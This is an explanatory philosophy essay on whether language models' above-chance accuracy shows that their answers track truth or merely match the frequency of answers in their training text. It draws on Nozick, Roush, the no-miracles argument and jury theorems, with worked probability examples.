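# What above-chance accuracy can show about whether a language model tracks truth

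## What do "tracking truth" and "matching frequency" mean?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many factual questions correctly, although almost every such question has more wrong answers than right ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives the example of a person's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A program that picked dates at random would almost never be right, so if a model gets many questions of this kind right, luck can't explain it.

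People disagree about what above-chance accuracy shows. On one view, the models track truth, meaning that their answers depend on the facts and would have been different had the facts been different. On the rival view, they match frequency, meaning that they reproduce the answers that are common in their training text, true or false, and score well because people mostly write down true things. Both phrases are loose. Making them exact requires some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer, and it changes part of the disagreement.

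### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give the highest probability to "be". To produce a whole answer, the system appends one token, runs the network on the longer text, and repeats.

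Developers set most of the weights' values in pretraining. The network processes text and code, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make each token that came next slightly more probable. Nobody labels the text as true or false. As an invented example, suppose that 100 passages name the capital of Australia, 70 as Canberra and 30 as Sydney. If the model gives Canberra the probability q and Sydney 1 − q, its average penalty in training is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = 0.7, Canberra's share of the passages. More generally, Kalai and colleagues say that the optimal base model, meaning the model after pretraining, is the one whose probabilities equal those of the training text, though reaching that optimum would take a prohibitive amount of data.

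Frequency-matching doesn't fully explain a model's answers. Millière and Buckner warn against a closely related inference, which they call the redescription fallacy: developers train models to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all the models do, so they cannot do anything as sophisticated as reasoning. This confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Also, many questions people ask a model never appeared word for word in its training text. For those questions, the model has no frequency to match and must get its probabilities from somewhere else. The source of those probabilities is a large part of what the two sides dispute.

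After pretraining, post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions instead of merely continuing documents. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which texts a model was trained on, describes as more next-token prediction on prompts paired with suitable responses. Next, people compare candidate responses, and developers train the model towards the preferred ones, either directly or through a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the raters' preferences. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, also uses response rankings that Claude itself produces. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a program that compares the last line of a solution with the known result. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes these stages in the same order.

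Training on ratings rewards answers that look right to the rater, while training on automatic checks rewards right answers, however rare they were on the web. After such training, "frequency in the training text" could mean an answer's share of the pretraining text, of the fine-tuning examples, or of the responses that earned a reward. Anyone who holds that a current chatbot matches frequency has to specify which of these they mean.

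The last step is choosing a token from the probabilities. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to them. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input always yields the same output, called the greedy answer. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before sampling by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), which compares temperatures of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, notes that T = 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, while T near 0 gives the greedy answer. If Canberra has a probability of 70% and Sydney 30%, sampling yields Canberra 70% of the time at T = 1, about 84% at T = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at T = 0.1.

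*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes greedy output as the output that most closely matches the common option. For one-word answers, that is a fair description of a model that has learned how often writers give each answer. It can fail for longer answers, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step rather than the most likely answer overall. If 60% of writers give the true answer but split evenly between two ways of beginning the sentence, and 40% give a false answer in one stock phrase, the false answer has the most common opening, so greedy decoding starts with it.

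### What it takes to track truth

The least demanding sense of truth-tracking is bare reliability. A process is reliable if most of what it produces is true. Alvin Goldman built a theory of justified belief on this idea in 1979, and the entry *Reliabilist Epistemology* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) explains that his theory leaves the required proportion of truths vague, except that it must be well above one half. Much research on language models uses a standard that is no stricter. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, observe that many studies credit a model with knowing a fact if it correctly fills in one blank, as in "The capital of Germany is __". (Reliability differs from calibration, which is agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.)

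Reliability alone can't settle the dispute, because a frequency-matcher can also be reliable. For example, a thermometer outside a window and an almanac that lists the usual temperature for each day of the year might both correctly give today's temperature as 12 degrees. In a town with very even weather, they might be equally accurate all year. But if a cold front had lowered the temperature to 4 degrees overnight, the thermometer would have shown 4 and the almanac would still have shown 12.

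The philosopher Robert Nozick made this kind of dependence central to his theory of knowledge in 1981. Besides requiring that a proposition p is true and that the person believes it, Nozick set two conditions. With "assert" in place of "believe", so that they apply to a model's answers, they read:

- Sensitivity: if p were false, the model would not assert p.
- Adherence: if p were true, the model would assert p.

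Adherence requires a model that asserts a true p to keep asserting it under small changes in circumstances that leave p true. A model fails this condition if its answer changes with the wording of the prompt while the fact stays the same. In an example from Fierro and colleagues, a model may complete one sentence about Germany's capital with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with "Hamburg".

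Replacing belief with assertion lets us check whether a system tracks truth without first deciding what it would be for a machine to believe something. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) separates truthfulness, where what a system says is true, from honesty, where the system believes what it says. Truthfulness, too, can be checked against the world without an account of machine belief. A thermometer, for example, tracks the temperature without believing anything. Finding out whether a language model tracks truth does not settle whether it has beliefs, understands what it writes or is conscious.

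Wolff's (1998) encyclopedia entry on Nozick's book *Philosophical Explanations* reports that his account allows a person to know "p and q" without knowing q, and that many philosophers take this to refute it. This is a serious objection to tracking as a definition of knowledge, but it matters less here, where the conditions serve only to describe whether an answer depends on a fact.

A different difficulty matters more. To judge what would happen if p were false, one has to pick out the relevant ways for p to be false, and Nozick's followers usually take those most similar to the actual world. Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, replaces the "if … were" conditions with conditional probabilities. Writing b(p) for believing p, they are:

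P(not-b(p) | not-p) > s

P(b(p) | p) > t

The thresholds s and t depend on how bad false positives and false negatives are for whoever is judging. Roush's earlier book, *Tracking Truth*, set both at 0.95, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Roush argues for using probabilities with an example about a tree. Physics allows a tiny cosmic ray to vaporise the tree in front of someone and then sit there looking exactly like it. A world where that happens is more similar to ours than one in which landscapers dig up the tree and truck it away. Yet the landscapers matter to whether the person knows the tree is there, and the cosmic ray doesn't, because it is too improbable. Conditional probabilities give each way of being wrong its proper weight without any measure of similarity between worlds.

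A model's results on a set of assorted statements do not directly estimate the probabilities in Roush's definition, which concern one proposition across the different ways the world might have been. Suppose we give a model a thousand assorted statements and count how many of the true ones it asserts and how many of the false ones it declines to assert. The two proportions resemble Roush's formulas, but they are another measure of reliability, and a system that repeated common claims would do well on both. Roush calls even the original definition schematic, since its probabilities are not yet determinate as stated.

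The sensitivity condition is undefined for mathematics because there is no possible situation in which, for example, 7 × 8 is not 56. Restating the condition in terms of probabilities does not help. Roush instead requires beliefs to respond to the relations between propositions, so someone who knows that q implies p will not go on believing q after giving up p. A natural way to extend this to language models is to change the numbers in a problem and see whether the answer changes as it should.

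Even when the answers are right, tracking truth matters because circumstances can change. An almanac, for example, is fine only until the weather is unusual. Plato has Socrates argue that a true opinion about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there as well as knowledge would. Roush, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Survival*, replies that Socrates overlooked road works and misleading sophists met on the way.

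### What it takes to match frequency

Critics of the truth-tracking view are often less exact about what models do instead. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a critique of how confidently models assert things, describes models as generating text that tracks patterns in their training data. At least three different mechanisms fit that description, and they would produce different behaviour.

One possible behaviour is share-copying, in which the model gives each answer string the probability that it has in the relevant text. If 30% of the relevant text names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model will answer "Sydney" about 300 times in 1,000 samples at T = 1. Pretraining would produce this behaviour if it succeeded completely.

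A model can also always give the most common answer, which in the same example is Canberra. Such a model can be more accurate than the average writer because it avoids errors that only a minority of writers make. But when most writers give the same wrong answer, the model gives that answer every time.

The loosest is following word associations or the style of the source, which needs no stored answer. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) gives the example of a model that states that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence might be true, but nothing about the sample helped to produce it.

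None of these is simple lookup. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, called Blockhead, that holds a conversation by finding each reply in a huge table of possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally like this, because they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. The more careful sceptics in their survey hold that models interpolate, doing well on cases close enough to their training examples and badly on others.

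For most purposes, critics need the version in which a model gives the most common answer. This version can explain a high score on well-known questions, and it makes definite predictions about where a model will fail. High scores are harder to explain by share-copying, because a model that copied shares would also repeat people's mistakes as often as people make them. With greedy decoding this difference largely disappears, since a share-copying model's greedy answer is usually the most common one. If no training text answers a question, however, there is no most common answer, and the critic has to appeal to associations instead.

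If the critic counts the rules of arithmetic among the "patterns in the text", then a model that follows those patterns gets its sums right by applying the correct rules, and it is hard to see what the critic still denies. Reynolds raises a similar worry about explaining a system's performance by how much usable information it has. Without a restriction on what counts as usable, the explanation can fit any result after the fact. An explanation based on association is worth testing only if the critic specifies the associations beforehand and without reference to which answers are true.

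### Why the two hypotheses overlap

The almanac's figures depend on the weather, because someone compiled them from years of thermometer readings. Had the climate been colder, the figures would have been lower. Similarly, the output of a model that copies what people write depends indirectly on the facts, because much of the time those people looked, measured or checked.

Write F for a fact, T for the training text and A for the model's answer. For a model working from its training alone, the influence runs F → T → A, and

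P(A | F) = Σ P(A | T) · P(T | F),

where the sum runs over the texts that people might have written. Now take a pure frequency-matcher that always gives the commonest answer, and suppose that on some topic the commonest answer comes out right 97% of the time, whatever the facts happen to be. Then the model asserts p with probability 0.97 if p is true, and refrains with probability at least 0.97 if p is false. It passes both of Roush's conditions at the 0.95 threshold. But hold the text fixed, as it is once training ends, and let the fact change. The model goes on asserting p, and its probability of refraining is zero. Whether a frequency-matcher tracks truth therefore depends on whether one lets the text vary along with the fact.

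Reynolds calls an output answerable to its target, the thing it is about, to the extent that a mismatch between the two can affect what the system produces or what people go on to accept. This relation is counterfactual, unlike reliability, which is statistical. (Reynolds also uses the word "truth-tracking", but for patterned support for getting things right, which is looser than Nozick's conditions.) Answerability is derivative when people's past corrections have shaped the model through training, and live when a new mismatch can still affect the answer being produced. Applying this distinction to how answers depend on facts gives two corresponding kinds of tracking, inherited and live.

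A model can inherit truth-tracking from its training text only if people corrected that text against the facts and the effects of those corrections survive training. Some causal connection between the text and its subject is not enough. Reynolds considers a model trained on dense propaganda. The propaganda may be as regular and persistent as a scientific literature, but its corrections served party discipline or persuasion, and inheriting them does not make the model track the facts.

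Inherited tracking is not always frequency-matching. A model might favour what specialists write over what most people write, and so give the right answer where the most common answer is wrong. Its answers would still depend on the facts only through other people's work, but a frequency-matcher could not do this. A defender of truth-tracking therefore does not have to show that a model has live access to the world, only that its answers follow the facts where the most common answers do not.

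Training with automatic checkers is an intermediate case. While the checker runs, mismatches between the model's output and an independent standard change the model. Reynolds concludes that this strengthens what the model inherits, because the corrections depended on something other than a rater's approval, but does not make the tracking live. After training, a model that learned arithmetic with a checker still has no way to check whether a figure it produces is right.

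Live tracking needs a route to the facts that is open when the model answers, such as a search of current records, a program that the model runs, or a sensor reading. Connecting such a tool is not enough, because a search over a stale index returns outdated records, and even a correct result doesn't help if it has no effect on the answer. Reynolds leaves aside the published dispute over whether models are indifferent to truth and asks only which facts have a route into the production or correction of an answer. These routes belong to what Reynolds calls the arrangement, meaning the model together with whatever records, tools and reviewers are active for the task. A high score from a model with a search engine is therefore evidence about the two together, and only weak evidence about what the model would track on its own.

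## What does beating chance rule out?

The argument from high scores to truth-tracking is usually informal: there are so many ways to be wrong that a model which is mostly right must be responding to the truth. Its steps are:

1. Each question has many possible answers, and only one of them is right.
2. If a model's answers did not depend on the truth, the model would rarely give the right one.
3. The model often gives the right one.
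4. Therefore, the model's answers depend on the truth.

The claim that questions have many wrong answers needs only small corrections. True-or-false questions have only one wrong answer, and some questions have several acceptable answers. The number of wrong answers also matters less than it seems to, because guessers don't consider them all equally likely. Someone guessing who invented the cotton gin will choose among a few dozen famous names, not billions of people. Nobody in this dispute denies that models are often right about well-known facts.

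The trouble lies in the word "depend" in the second step. In a purely statistical sense, the step is provable. Pick a question at random from the test, and let A be the model's answer and F the right answer. If A and F are statistically independent, then

P(A = F) = Σ P(A = a) · P(F = a) ≤ max P(F = a),

where the sum and the maximum run over the possible answers a. In words, a model whose answers have no relation to the truth can't expect to score more than the share of questions that have the most common right answer. For birthdays spread evenly over the year, that share is 1 in 365. A model that does far better over many questions must be giving answers that are related to the truth.

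But this is a relation across questions, whereas truth-tracking, as Nozick defines it, concerns what the model would have answered to a single question if the fact had been different. The almanac of usual temperatures passes the statistical test because it lists high figures for July and low ones for January, but it still gives the wrong figure on the morning of a cold front. So the argument works only if "depend" has the weak, statistical sense throughout. In the strong sense, the second step is false, because a system can often be right without being sensitive to the facts.

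### A hundred birthdays

Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 100 people and a model gets 60 right. A program that picks dates at random, ignoring 29 February, would get 0.27 right on average, and would get three or more right about once in 370 tests. Its probability of getting at least 60 right is

P(X ≥ 60) = Σ C(100, k) · (1/365)ᵏ · (364/365)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹²⁶,

where k runs from 60 to 100 and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. No one needs to take blind guessing seriously after that.

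Suppose another program looks up each person in a table that lists the date occurring most often beside that person's name in a large collection of documents. For 60 of the people that date is correct, and for the other 40 somebody made a mistake that others copied. The program never checks a date against a birth certificate, yet it scores 60 with probability 1. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, is more than 10¹²⁵ to 1 in favour of this program over the random one.

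A model that tracks the truth could get the same score. Its answers could follow the birth records for 60 people, making those dates right, while it has no access to the records of the other 40 and gets them wrong. This model also scores 60 with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio between it and the table is 1. The enormous number from the first calculation doesn't help us choose between them.

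Neither hypothesis predicts a particular score until someone specifies how much of the table is correct or how many of the birthdays the model tracks. Deciding that 60% of the table is correct after seeing a score of 60 may look like cheating, but explaining the score by truth-tracking requires the same adjustment. The figure for the table could be found independently, by counting the dates in the documents.

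### Whose guesses count as chance?

The expected score from blind guessing varies with the question. Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, compares language models' false answers with a pupil's guesses in an exam. When Alexander didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question, he filled in bubble C, which schoolchildren believed to be the best bet. He gives Thomas Edison a 10% chance of being the answer to any "who invented" question in American history. For a question about who negotiated a purchase of land from Mexico, he suggests "John Smith", which he says is the name of one person in 10,000. He reckons that writing "John Smith" for every short answer he didn't know might have earned him about one extra point in his whole time at school.

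These guessers know nothing about the particular question, but they do know what kind of answer it needs and which answers of that kind are common. If I stands for what a guesser knows, the best it can do is

chance accuracy = average over questions of max P(F = a | I).

Chance accuracy equals one over the number of answers only when the guesser has no reason to prefer any of them. On four-option questions, if the examiner put the right answer under C 30% of the time, a pupil who always chose C would score 30%, not 25%. A pupil who could also dismiss two options as absurd would score about 50%.

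How surprising a score is depends heavily on which guesser it is compared with. The figures below are for 60 or more correct answers out of 100, assuming the questions are independent.

| Guesser | Chance of being right on each question | Expected score | Probability of 60 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin on true-or-false questions | 1 in 2 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Picks one of four options at random | 1 in 4 | 25 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
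| Always answers "Edison" | 1 in 10 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Picks a day of the year at random | 1 in 365 | 0.27 | 2 × 10⁻¹²⁶ |
| Always answers "John Smith" | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻²¹² |

The assumption of independence can fail when questions share an answer. On a test about the phonograph and the electric light, for example, a pupil who always answered "Edison" might get full marks.

A guesser's expected score rises as it learns more, and there is no obvious point at which it stops guessing. It might learn that the question asks for a surname, then that the person was American, then that the person was a diplomat in the 1850s. If it eventually learns how often documents pair each possible answer with the words of the question, it is a frequency-matcher. "Above chance" therefore means little until someone specifies what the guesser knows. A model would have to beat the frequency-matcher's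 score to support the claim that it tracks truth rather than matching frequencies. That score depends on what people have written and hardly at all on how many wrong answers exist.

### What philosophers conclude from accuracy

Philosophers who argue about language models and truth mostly agree that the models do better than blind guessing. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, still cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth, because the network estimates which words are likely to come next. A model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went once the ring was gone with "the Shire". To a reader, these are a fact about the world, the words of a nursery rhyme and an event in a novel,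 but the network makes the same kind of estimate in all three cases. Shanahan allows that a model contains knowledge, but only as an encyclopaedia does, and it would be a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda.

This conclusion is stronger than the examples support. "Neil Armstrong" is the likely continuation because Armstrong walked on the Moon and people wrote about it, while "The Shire" is likely because of what Tolkien wrote. The first answer therefore depends, through text, on an event and the second on a work of fiction, whether or not the network treats facts and fictions differently. That dependence is enough for inherited tracking if the text followed the facts.

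Shanahan has since narrowed the claim. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects the reading that a model is "just" a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. He explains that his point was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. The word originally applies to someone who can find something out and change what they say as a result. A simple chatbot can't go and check whether a particular pot is full of water. The word becomes more fitting as developers add image inputs, web searches, running code and eventually a robot's body. In the terms used here, checking the pot tests live tracking, while a quiz question about Armstrong tests at most inherited tracking. A model could pass the quiz and fail the pot test, which Shanahan's later position allows.

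A widely discussed 2024 critique grants that ChatGPT's accuracy is above chance but argues that the chatbot produces "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. According to a passage that Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, a likely continuation of a text may well be true, so if people are more accurate than chance, true sentences will be more likely than false ones. A chatbot could then beat chance without intending to convey truths. Human bluffers do the same, since a good bluff usually contains some truth.

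This brief version of the frequency-matching explanation omits a condition. A frequency-matching model does well only if the writers' mistakes are scattered or rare. Writers can be far more accurate than chance while most of what they write is false. Suppose 5% of the documents that mention someone's birthday give the right date, about 18 times the rate for random dates. If the other 95% are spread evenly over the remaining 364 days, each wrong date appears in only 0.26% of the documents, and a model that picks the most common date will be right. But if 40% of the documents give the same wrong date, the model will be wrong, even though the writers are as accurate as before. Whether the mistakes are scattered or rare depends on the topic, and we can't infer it from the fact that writers beat chance.

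The critique's main conclusion, that chatbots are indifferent to truth, is compatible with their tracking it. For example, a pupil who only wants to sound clever but copies from a good encyclopaedia gives answers that depend on the facts.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply to Shanahan's original argument and to Emily Bender and colleagues, who had called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together word sequences without reference to meaning. They think both arguments overlook the difference between an end and the means to it. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make money. Decision theory describes rational agents in the same way: they aim only at what they value, and they use beliefs about the world to get it. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text might do so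 partly by distinguishing true statements from false ones.

They also describe how this could work. Statisticians often predict what they can observe by estimating something they can't, called a latent variable. To predict a series of coin tosses, for example, they can estimate the coin's bias and use it to predict the next toss. This can save a lot of computation, and Levinstein and Herrmann would find it fairly surprising if there were no useful way to describe language models as doing something similar. Facts about the world might be among a model's latent variables, because a single fact, such as who walked on the Moon first, helps to predict many different sentences.

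It is less clear how far the analogy with the investor goes. She loses money when her beliefs are false, whereas a model in pretraining is penalised for failing to predict the next word, whether or not the text is true. When a writer believes a myth, the best prediction is the myth. So training rewards tracking what writers will say, and rewards tracking the facts only insofar as writers follow them. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves cite evolutionary models in which organisms gain nothing from accurate beliefs, or even do better without them. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Their argument defeats the claim that a text predictor cannot track truth, but it gives no reason to think that a particular high score came from tracking truth.

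In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from ChatGPT's answers rather than how it produces them. They say that when someone asks it for the capital of France, anyone can observe that it understands the question and answers correctly. They then add linking principles. One is that a system that reliably answers many different questions about a subject correctly must know something about it. Others link knowledge to belief, and answering to action, intentions and goals. From these, they conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. They present the links as reasonable steps that strong contrary evidence could overturn, not as definitions.

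Like Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever reject the inference from "the model predicts text" to "the model just predicts text". A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has shown this, and that a sceptic who excludes understanding from what needs explaining has assumed the conclusion.

That is a fair reply to the sceptic, but the step from answers to knowledge doesn't distinguish truth-tracking from frequency-matching. Suppose the documents behind the table of birthdays were improved until 99% of its entries were right. If its outputs count as answers, then by Cappelen and Dever's principle the table knows people's birthdays, and a frequency-matcher can have knowledge in this sense. If they don't count, because the table doesn't understand the question, then correct outputs alone don't show that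 something is answering questions, so a list of ChatGPT's correct replies isn't enough to show that ChatGPT is answering them.

People face the same problem when they judge each other. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that the student has learned arithmetic, but then finds that the student scores no better than chance on other teachers' tests. Perhaps the tutor had been reusing questions and the student had memorised the answers, which would explain the original scores better than knowing arithmetic would. Grzankowski and colleagues add that isolated failures can mislead too. For instance, language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as separate letters. That failure is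 weak evidence about whether they can count.

### The no-miracles argument

Philosophers of science have debated a very similar inference for decades. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true. Their best-known argument, which Hilary Putnam put forward in 1975, is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) extends this no-miracles argument to neural networks, including those that model language and write code. On this view, the networks' accurate predictions about new cases would be a miracle unless their internal representations corresponded at least roughly to things in the world.

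The standard objection concerns base rates. Let S mean that a theory is successful and T that it is approximately true. The argument assumes that P(S | T) is high and P(S | not-T) is low, and concludes that P(T | S) is high. But by Bayes's theorem,

P(T | S) = P(S | T) · P(T) / [P(S | T) · P(T) + P(S | not-T) · P(not-T)],

so the conclusion also depends on P(T), the proportion of theories that are true to begin with. Suppose that true theories succeed 90% of the time and false ones 10% of the time. If half of all candidate theories are true, a successful theory has a 90% probability of being true. If only 1% are true, the probability is about 8%, because the false theories are so numerous that they account for most of the successes. Opponents of realism think that true theories are rare, so a realist can't simply assume that they are common.

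One response is to consider many theories together. Suppose that a fraction r of the theories in some field succeed. This is something people can count. If t is the fraction that are approximately true, then r = P(S | T) · t + P(S | not-T) · (1 − t), and therefore

t = [r − P(S | not-T)] / [P(S | T) − P(S | not-T)].

If 90% of true theories and 10% of false ones succeed, as before, and 30% of all theories succeed, then t, the share of theories that are true, is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The probability that a successful theory is true is then 75%. The realist no longer has to assume a base rate, because it can be calculated from the overall success rate.

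Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel apply this version to AI. Their original formulation replaces "the theory is approximately true" with "the system accurately represents its target", and their main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino-acid sequences. They claim only that the argument for AI is as good as the argument for science. Training explains how the developers came to have a successful system but leaves open why the finished system succeeds, since an identical system that appeared on a server with no history would predict protein shapes just as well. This is the reply to the objection that training explains AlphaFold's success without any appeal to accurate representation.

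This reply doesn't apply to frequency-matching, which describes what a finished system does, not how it came about. Frequency-matching also undermines the argument's other assumption, that success is unlikely without accurate representation or, here, truth-tracking. Suppose that before the birthday test someone gives blind guessing a probability of 90%, frequency-matching 8% and truth-tracking 2%, and thinks that either of the last two would produce the model's score with a probability of 0.9. After the test, blind guessing is ruled out, frequency-matching has risen to 80% and truth-tracking to 20%. The score supports truth-tracking, making it ten times as probable as before, but frequency-matching is still four times as probable as truth-tracking, the same ratio as before the test.

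Counting successes across many models doesn't help either. If trackers succeed 90% of the time and non-trackers 80% of the time, and 85% of models succeed, the formula gives a tracker share of one half. A particular model's success then raises the probability that it is a tracker from 50% to only 53%. If the two success rates are equal, the formula becomes 0/0, and the number of successful models doesn't indicate how many track truth.

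In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) now defend a weaker conclusion, which they consider more plausible. They argue that predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations" inside a system, which would count as representations if they were also about something. Their example is GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts the weather. They point out that even opponents of realism could accept this conclusion. However, it is less useful for ruling out frequency-matching. A stored list of the most common birthdays might well count as a quasi-representation, since its entries match the facts in most cases.

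Other philosophers doubt that accurate prediction shows even that much about a network's relation to its subject. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that a scientific representation has to support justified inferences from the model to its target, and that a general-purpose network doesn't do so merely by predicting well. On Kieval's account, scientists have better grounds for trusting that a network has picked up the target's real structure when they have also built knowledge of the target into its design.

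Realists also tend to give more weight to a theory's successes when the theory was not built to produce them. For example, general relativity impressed physicists by predicting that the Sun would bend starlight. Philosophers say that a theory accommodates evidence when its makers used that evidence to construct it, and many think that accommodation confirms a theory less than prediction does. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, apply this distinction to machine learning. They count a correct output as an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and as a prediction if it did not.

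To see how the definition works in practice, they trained an image-recognition network to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue slides from one Dutch hospital. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen cancerous patch above a healthy one, which would happen half the time by chance. It did so 98% of the time on new slides from the same hospital, and 94% of the time on 34,904 patches from another hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently. Although none of these images had been used to train the network, Pizzochero and Ratti don't count all its correct outputs as predictions, because the new images share patterns with those used to select the network during training. They place outputs on a scale between prediction and accommodation, and suggest that most of machine learning's successes lie towards the accommodation end. A language model's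 answer to who first walked on the Moon must lie very near that end, since its training text contains the answer many times.

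## How accurate would a model be that only matched frequencies?

To find the score that a truth-tracking model would have to beat, take one question and let c be the share of relevant passages that give the right answer. Suppose the other passages split evenly over N wrong answers, so that each wrong answer has a share of (1 − c)/N. A frequency-matcher that samples at a temperature of 1 is then right with probability c. Its greedy answer, if one word long, is right whenever

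c > (1 − c)/N, or equivalently c > 1/(N + 1).

If 10% of the passages give the right answer and the other 90% are split evenly over 50 wrong answers, each wrong answer appears in only 1.8% of the passages. The right answer is then the most common one, so the greedy answer is always right. It would stay right until the share of right passages fell to about 2%.

Now suppose that one of the wrong answers is a popular myth found in 60% of the passages, while the other 49 wrong answers share 30%. The right answer still appears in 10%, but greedy decoding now always picks the myth. The table gives the probability of a right answer in both cases at several temperatures.

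| Setting | Mistakes spread over 50 answers | One myth has 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 38% | 2.7% |
| Temperature 0.1 | more than 99.99% | less than 0.01% |
| Greedy answer | 100% | 0% |

Over a whole test, a frequency-matcher that samples its answers has an expected score equal to the average of c. One that decodes greedily scores the proportion of questions on which c > m, where m is the share of the most common wrong answer. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and on each one 10% of the passages give the right answer. On 80 questions the wrong answers are so scattered that each is less common than the right one, and on the other 20 a single myth is more common than the right answer. Sampling would get about 10 questions right, while greedy decoding would get 80, even though 90% of the passages are wrong.

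Having more possible wrong answers makes it harder to be right by blind guessing but easier to be right by matching frequencies, provided that writers' mistakes scatter over those answers. If 10% of passages are right and the mistakes split evenly over 50 wrong answers, each wrong answer has a 1.8% share and the greedy answer is right. If the mistakes split evenly over only 5 wrong answers, each has an 18% share and the greedy answer is wrong.

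### Passages as voters

A greedy frequency-matcher in effect uses plurality voting, in which each passage has one vote and the answer with the most votes wins. Plurality voting can be much more accurate than the individual voters. The oldest result showing this is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which concerns a choice between two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

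Passages that are right 10% of the time don't meet Condorcet's condition. But List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved a version of his theorem for plurality voting over many options, in which each voter only has to be more likely to pick the right option than any particular wrong one. This is enough because, by the law of large numbers, the proportions of votes in a large electorate settle close to the underlying probabilities, so even a small lead in probability almost certainly becomes a lead in votes. If mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options, each voter's probability of being right has to exceed one divided by the number of options, which is the condition for the greedy answer above.

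The theorem also implies that adding voters can make a group less accurate. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) shows that as the number of independent voters grows, the probability that the right answer wins approaches 1 if it has the largest share, 0 if a wrong answer has a larger share, and 1/r if it ties with others in an r-way lead.

These limits assume many votes, and List and Goodin calculated how many are needed. If 35% of voters favor the right option and the other four options attract 20%, 15%, 15% and 15%, the right option wins 51% of the time among 11 voters, 88% among 51 and 97% among 101. With three options and a lead of only 34% to 33% and 33%, the right option wins outright less than half the time even among 1,001 voters. Frequency-matching is therefore reliable only when the right answer has a clear lead or there is a lot of text. In the example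 with 50 wrong answers, 100 passages would contain about ten right answers and about two copies of each wrong one. But if only ten passages mentioned the topic, there would be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them was right.

Engineers used repetition in data to answer questions well before modern language models. Brill, Dumais and Banko's *An Analysis of the AskMSR Question-Answering System* describes a Microsoft Research program that relied on the redundancy of its data rather than on sophisticated linguistic analysis of questions and candidate answers.

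Voting can also make a model more accurate than everyone it learned from, without giving it access to facts they lacked. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved this for an idealised model that learns the exact mixture of its sources' answers, where each source is equally likely to have answered any given question. At a temperature of 1, the model's score is the average of its sources' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. At a low temperature, it takes something like a majority vote and can beat them all if their mistakes differ.

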